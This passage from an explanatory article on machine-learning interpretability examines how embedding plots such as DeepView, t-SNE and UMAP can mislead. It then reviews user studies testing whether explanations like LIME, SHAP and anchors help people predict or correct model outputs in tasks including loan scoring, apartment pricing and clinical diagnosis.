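1. DeepView places the data on the page with a version of UMAP whose distance measure emphasises directions in which the network's predictions change.
2. It lays a regular grid over the page and converts each grid position back into an artificial input.
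3. The network classifies these inputs, and DeepView records the predicted classes and how certain the network is.
4. DeepView colours the background of the plot accordingly.

The background contains new information because it comes from running the network on inputs between the data points. A viewer can see whether an input lies deep inside a region or close to its edge. Schulz and colleagues suggest using the method to inspect outliers, adversarial inputs (altered to fool the network) and poisoned data (planted to corrupt training).

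But each position on the page could correspond to many different inputs, and DeepView tests only one of them, so it can miss decision boundaries in directions that the page doesn't show. The artificial inputs may also be off-distribution. In the loan example, the line passes through (1, 0.2), but no applicant can answer 0.2 to the yes/no question about low debt. And because the layout emphasises changes in the prediction, it separates the predicted classes partly by design. Islands in a DeepView plot are therefore even weaker evidence that the network separates the classes well. The viewer also still has to find out which features change the network's decisions.

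### How often people misread the plots

Jeon and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that combines data analysis with interactive graphics. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. In 44% of cases, researchers gave no reason for their choice of method.

The researchers counted it as misuse when a method doesn't preserve the structure that the task requires. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. For comparing distances, densities or the separation between classes, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve all distances. By this standard, judging a network by the gaps between clusters in its embedding plot is a misuse of t-SNE or UMAP. These methods can show whether classes mix, but they tend to exaggerate how far apart the classes are.

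Misuse was common with every major method. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were at least partly unsuitable. t-SNE had the most misuses. UMAP had the highest misuse rate, which must therefore be about half or more. Misuse persisted in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared.

These rates measure mismatches between method and task, not false conclusions, and they depend on how the researchers classified the tasks. For example, the researchers relied on a user study to classify t-SNE as suitable for finding outliers, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can hide extreme outliers. The review also covers many kinds of data, so it doesn't show how often people misread plots of neural networks.

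Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why misuse continues. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or visually pleasing, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. If researchers adjust a plot until separate groups appear, the separation is partly a result of the settings they chose.

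Eight specialists in these methods gave further reasons. Five blamed the convenience of t-SNE and UMAP software, since alternatives are harder to find and run. Two thought people may naturally prefer clearly separated clusters.

Jeon and colleagues propose software that adjusts the settings automatically and warns about unsuitable choices but lets the user choose the method, because full automation could discourage people from learning what the plots mean. They also recommend tutorials and workshops, since published guides have had little effect. For now, they suggest deciding on the task, choosing a method and a quality measure that suit it, using that measure to select the settings, and marking the points that the plot represents badly.

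Similar problems exist outside computer science. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers often misinterpreted the results, especially when they read the plots by eye. PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in these fields, so avoiding the newer methods isn't enough to prevent mistakes.

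They also describe a practice that resembles the island argument. Researchers check that a plot shows groups they already know, take this as validation of the data and the method, and then look for new groups in the same plot. Recovering known groups is some evidence that the plot is useful, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar group is real.

### Testing what a plot suggests

The simplest check is to repeat the observation with the full embeddings. Several of the experts interviewed by Sivaraman and colleagues do this by listing a point's nearest neighbours in the original space. To check an apparent gap, researchers can compute the silhouette score of the full embeddings. If colours suggest that the embeddings contain information about a property, researchers can train a small model to predict that property from the embeddings and test it on new inputs. Tuononen and colleagues did this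 for two properties of the radio signals, the speed of the user's device and the spread in arrival times caused by echoes. The predictions were poor for both, so any pattern in a plot coloured by these properties would be suspect.

Another check is to vary the settings and the random starting layout. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried 20 combinations of two UMAP settings and chose one by how widely the points spread out, which they describe as a visual aid and not a measure of quality. To support a claim about subgroups, it would be more useful to report whether they appear in most of the 20 plots. A pattern that persists across settings may still be a distortion they all produce, so this check can't replace the comparison with the full embeddings.

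Neither check shows whether the pattern affects the prediction, but a calculation can help for the last hidden layer. If an embedding in that layer changes by Δh, the score of class k changes by exactly wₖ·Δh. In the loan network with the extra unit, moving from the southern to the northern island changes the embedding by (0, 0, 10). The output weights are (0.3, 0.5, 0), so the score does not change. Moving from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) is a tenth as far but raises the score by 0.5.

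Testing whether an input feature matters requires changing that feature or the parts of the network that respond to it. Dreyer and colleagues did both with the melanoma network. They removed the 40 of 512 neurons in its last hidden layer that they had labelled as responding to misleading cues. Accuracy improved slightly on images without such cues. But when they added a red tint to images of other skin conditions, accuracy on these images still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artificial rulers, plasters and red tints greatly reduced this effect. The remaining neurons must therefore have carried much of the information about redness, even though the researchers had not labelled them this way.

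## Whether people understand a model better with these explanations

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them understand a model better. Measures such as fidelity and stability compare an explanation with the model or with another explanation, and can be computed without anyone reading it. In experiments so far, explanations have helped in some tasks, made no measurable difference in others, and sometimes made a model's mistakes harder to notice.

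"Understanding" is hard to measure directly, so researchers test abilities that should come with it.

| Ability | Example with the loan scorer |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation: predicting the output for a new input | Will the scorer approve someone with a steady income and high debt? |
| Counterfactual simulation: predicting the response to a change | What happens to the approved applicant's score if their debt becomes high? |
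| Error detection | Is this score wrong for an applicant with unusual circumstances? |
| Better decisions | Do loan officers choose more borrowers who repay when they see an explanation as well as the score? |

A correct explanation may not help with all of these. With the population as the baseline, low debt has an interventional Shapley value of 0.1875 for the approved applicant. Someone might subtract this from the applicant's score of 0.9 and expect a score of about 0.71 with high debt, which would still mean approval. The score would in fact be 0.4, which would mean refusal.

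Trust, satisfaction and the feeling of having understood differ from actual understanding, and researchers usually measure them with ratings. People can give high ratings to an explanation they have misread. They may also follow a model's advice more often after seeing an explanation, but this is an improvement only when the advice is right.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested both kinds of simulation with 32 students who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

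In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the network's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students could not do well just by giving the correct answers.

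The study compared LIME and anchors with three other kinds of explanation. The decision boundary method lists edits that would change the prediction. The prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by finding the most similar stored example in its embedding space, and shows the student that example. The third combined the other four methods.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, film reviews (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, incomes (percentage points) |
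|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME improved their accuracy on incomes, which was the only statistically significant change. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, the only significant change was a 9.5-point improvement in counterfactual predictions with prototypes.

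Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one even if no explanation had any effect. The result for LIME is therefore encouraging but needs repeating. The margins of error are wide, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits from the other methods.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network rated a sentence positive, and the anchor's only condition was the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced this word with "teary" and changed two others, and the network rated it negative. The anchor did not help, because it applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet". LIME gave tiny weights to all three changed words, which suggested that the rating would stay positive. After seeing explanations, the students got only 7 of 13 responses right.

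The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, although it clearly helped on only one. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for incomes was similar. People's ratings of an explanation may therefore reveal little about whether it helps them.

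### Readable models and unusual cases

Even an exactly correct explanation can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The coefficients were the model's actual calculation, so no surrogate could misstate it. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

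In the first experiment, participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better than the others at predicting its output. The reported test statistic implies a large difference, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than participants who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Following them more closely would have made their price estimates more accurate.

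The experiment also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for this apartment was far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who did not see them. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations by the same kind of calculation, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with lower prices.

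The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer had a significant effect. Both results fit this explanation, although the third experiment also changed which earlier estimate participants could see when they gave their final answer.

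All four experiments used simple linear models and members of the public, so professionals may behave differently. Still, the results suggest two easy precautions for any kind of explanation. Users can make their own estimate first, and the software can warn them about unusual inputs.

### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Technical training does not prevent people from misreading these explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) built six common problems into an exercise on predicting income. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

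Of the eleven data scientists who did the exercise, five used SHAP and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. On average, they identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike at 38 and could not explain it, but still concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it.

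The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group said they were suspicious of the model or the explanations, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

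Participants with the GAM read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP and found the task less demanding. But the two tools explained different models, so the difference may not be due entirely to the charts. The study shows how people misread explanations, but because everyone had one of the tools, it can't show whether they would have done better without any.

Experience may help. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*. They found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

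### Clinicians with and without explanations

To find out what an explanation adds, a study has to compare people's performance with and without it when they see the same predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) did this with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions) was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, a small effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

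Less experienced clinicians may benefit more. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them with a variant of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. For the approved loan applicant, with a baseline of zeros, this variant would give income and debt together a score of 0.5, the part of the scorer's formula that depends on both. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately. Senior clinicians' accuracy changed little, although both groups became more confident. The accuracy result is for the whole system, including the recommended dose, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the explanations.

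It is also unclear how well these explanations describe the network. He et al. added medical knowledge as constraints when they calculated the scores, and doctors judged the results by clinical guidelines and their own expertise. The constraints make an explanation more medically sensible. But if the network relied on something medically irrelevant, they could hide it, making the explanation more convincing but less accurate.

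Many other studies ask professionals only for their opinions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a network that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians rated their agreement that each kind increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.54 for importance scores, 0.37 for counterfactual explanations (changes that would lower the predicted risk) and 0.30 for anchors. The clinicians also said that importance scores improved their understanding most.

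Neither rating shows that the clinicians could predict the network's behaviour. An expert had confirmed that all five patients appeared to be at high risk, as the network predicted, so the study could not show whether the clinicians would also have trusted a mistaken prediction. The importance scores came from Integrated Gradients, which in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues was usually little better than guessing at predicting how a small change in a feature would affect the output.

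Readers' ratings of written explanations also can't show whether they interpret them correctly. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports a language model had written from SHAP scores increased their trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared text with charts among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1, a method based on removing one feature at a time, more than SHAP. Much of this preference seems to have come from the text format, which may be easier to read, rather than from the scores.

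How often people use explanations is also a poor measure of how well they understand the model. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that nurses who looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules more often were more satisfied (correlation 0.456). The study did not test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them.

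### When the advice is wrong

AI advice can improve average performance and still do harm in individual cases. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was incorrect. At these rates, the advice has to be right more than 70% of the time to improve average accuracy. These figures are for advice in general, not for explanations.

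Ideally, an explanation would help people reject wrong advice without making them ignore good advice. A chart of Shapley values looks just as complete for a wrong prediction as for a right one, because the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction in both cases. To spot a wrong prediction, the reader has to notice that the model has given weight to something irrelevant, as most students in the husky and wolf study did when LIME highlighted the snow.

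There is some evidence that these explanations can help in medicine. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested people identifying genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their average confidence fell by 0.154 if they also saw which areas of the face had influenced it, and by 0.056 if they saw only the prediction. When the AI was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with the explanation and 0.296 without it. Both differences are in the desired direction, but the standard errors were large, and confidence doesn't measure whether a diagnosis is correct.

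Results from other clinical studies conflict. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately included both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations accompanying incorrect predictions led to poorer decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), summarizing research that preceded their own study of sonographers, write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood".

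### When explanations are likely to help

The most useful account of these differences may be that an explanation improves a decision only if it gives people relevant information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on this basis. In one, all three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts. In the other, explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could work out for themselves. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

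This could also be why the junior clinicians in the insulin study improved but the senior ones did not. Explanations may also add little to what simpler information provides. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which explanations of single predictions did not improve performance or trust significantly more than the model's confidence scores did. A confidence score is much easier to produce and harder to mistake for the reason behind a prediction.

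The evidence has clear weaknesses. Many of the studies are small, and participants often work on artificial tasks with nothing at stake. Several of the models are also simple or old. The income network that Hase and Bansal used had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the apartment experiments used linear regression. These results may not apply to explanations of large language models. Studies also measure different outcomes, so their results are hard to combine into one estimate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey of user studies, which found that results are often inconsistent even for the same type of outcome.

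Researchers cannot tell from an experiment with people whether an explanation was misread or wrong unless they also check the explanation against the model. LIME may have done little to help the students with film reviews because they misunderstood the weights, or because the weights described the network badly. People can also do well on a test with a wrong explanation. Someone who believes the surrogate that uses address instead of income would pass a forward simulation test on real loan applicants. A counterfactual test would reveal the mistake only if it changed income or address without changing the other.

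None of these experiments compared people who had an embedding plot with people who did not. The interviews and reviews of published papers discussed earlier show that people often misuse these plots, but they did not test whether a plot helps anyone predict what a network will do. The closest evidence is the result for prototypes, which also rely on similarity between embeddings. But those students saw the text or record of one similar example next to the input, which is much easier to interpret than a position among thousands of points.
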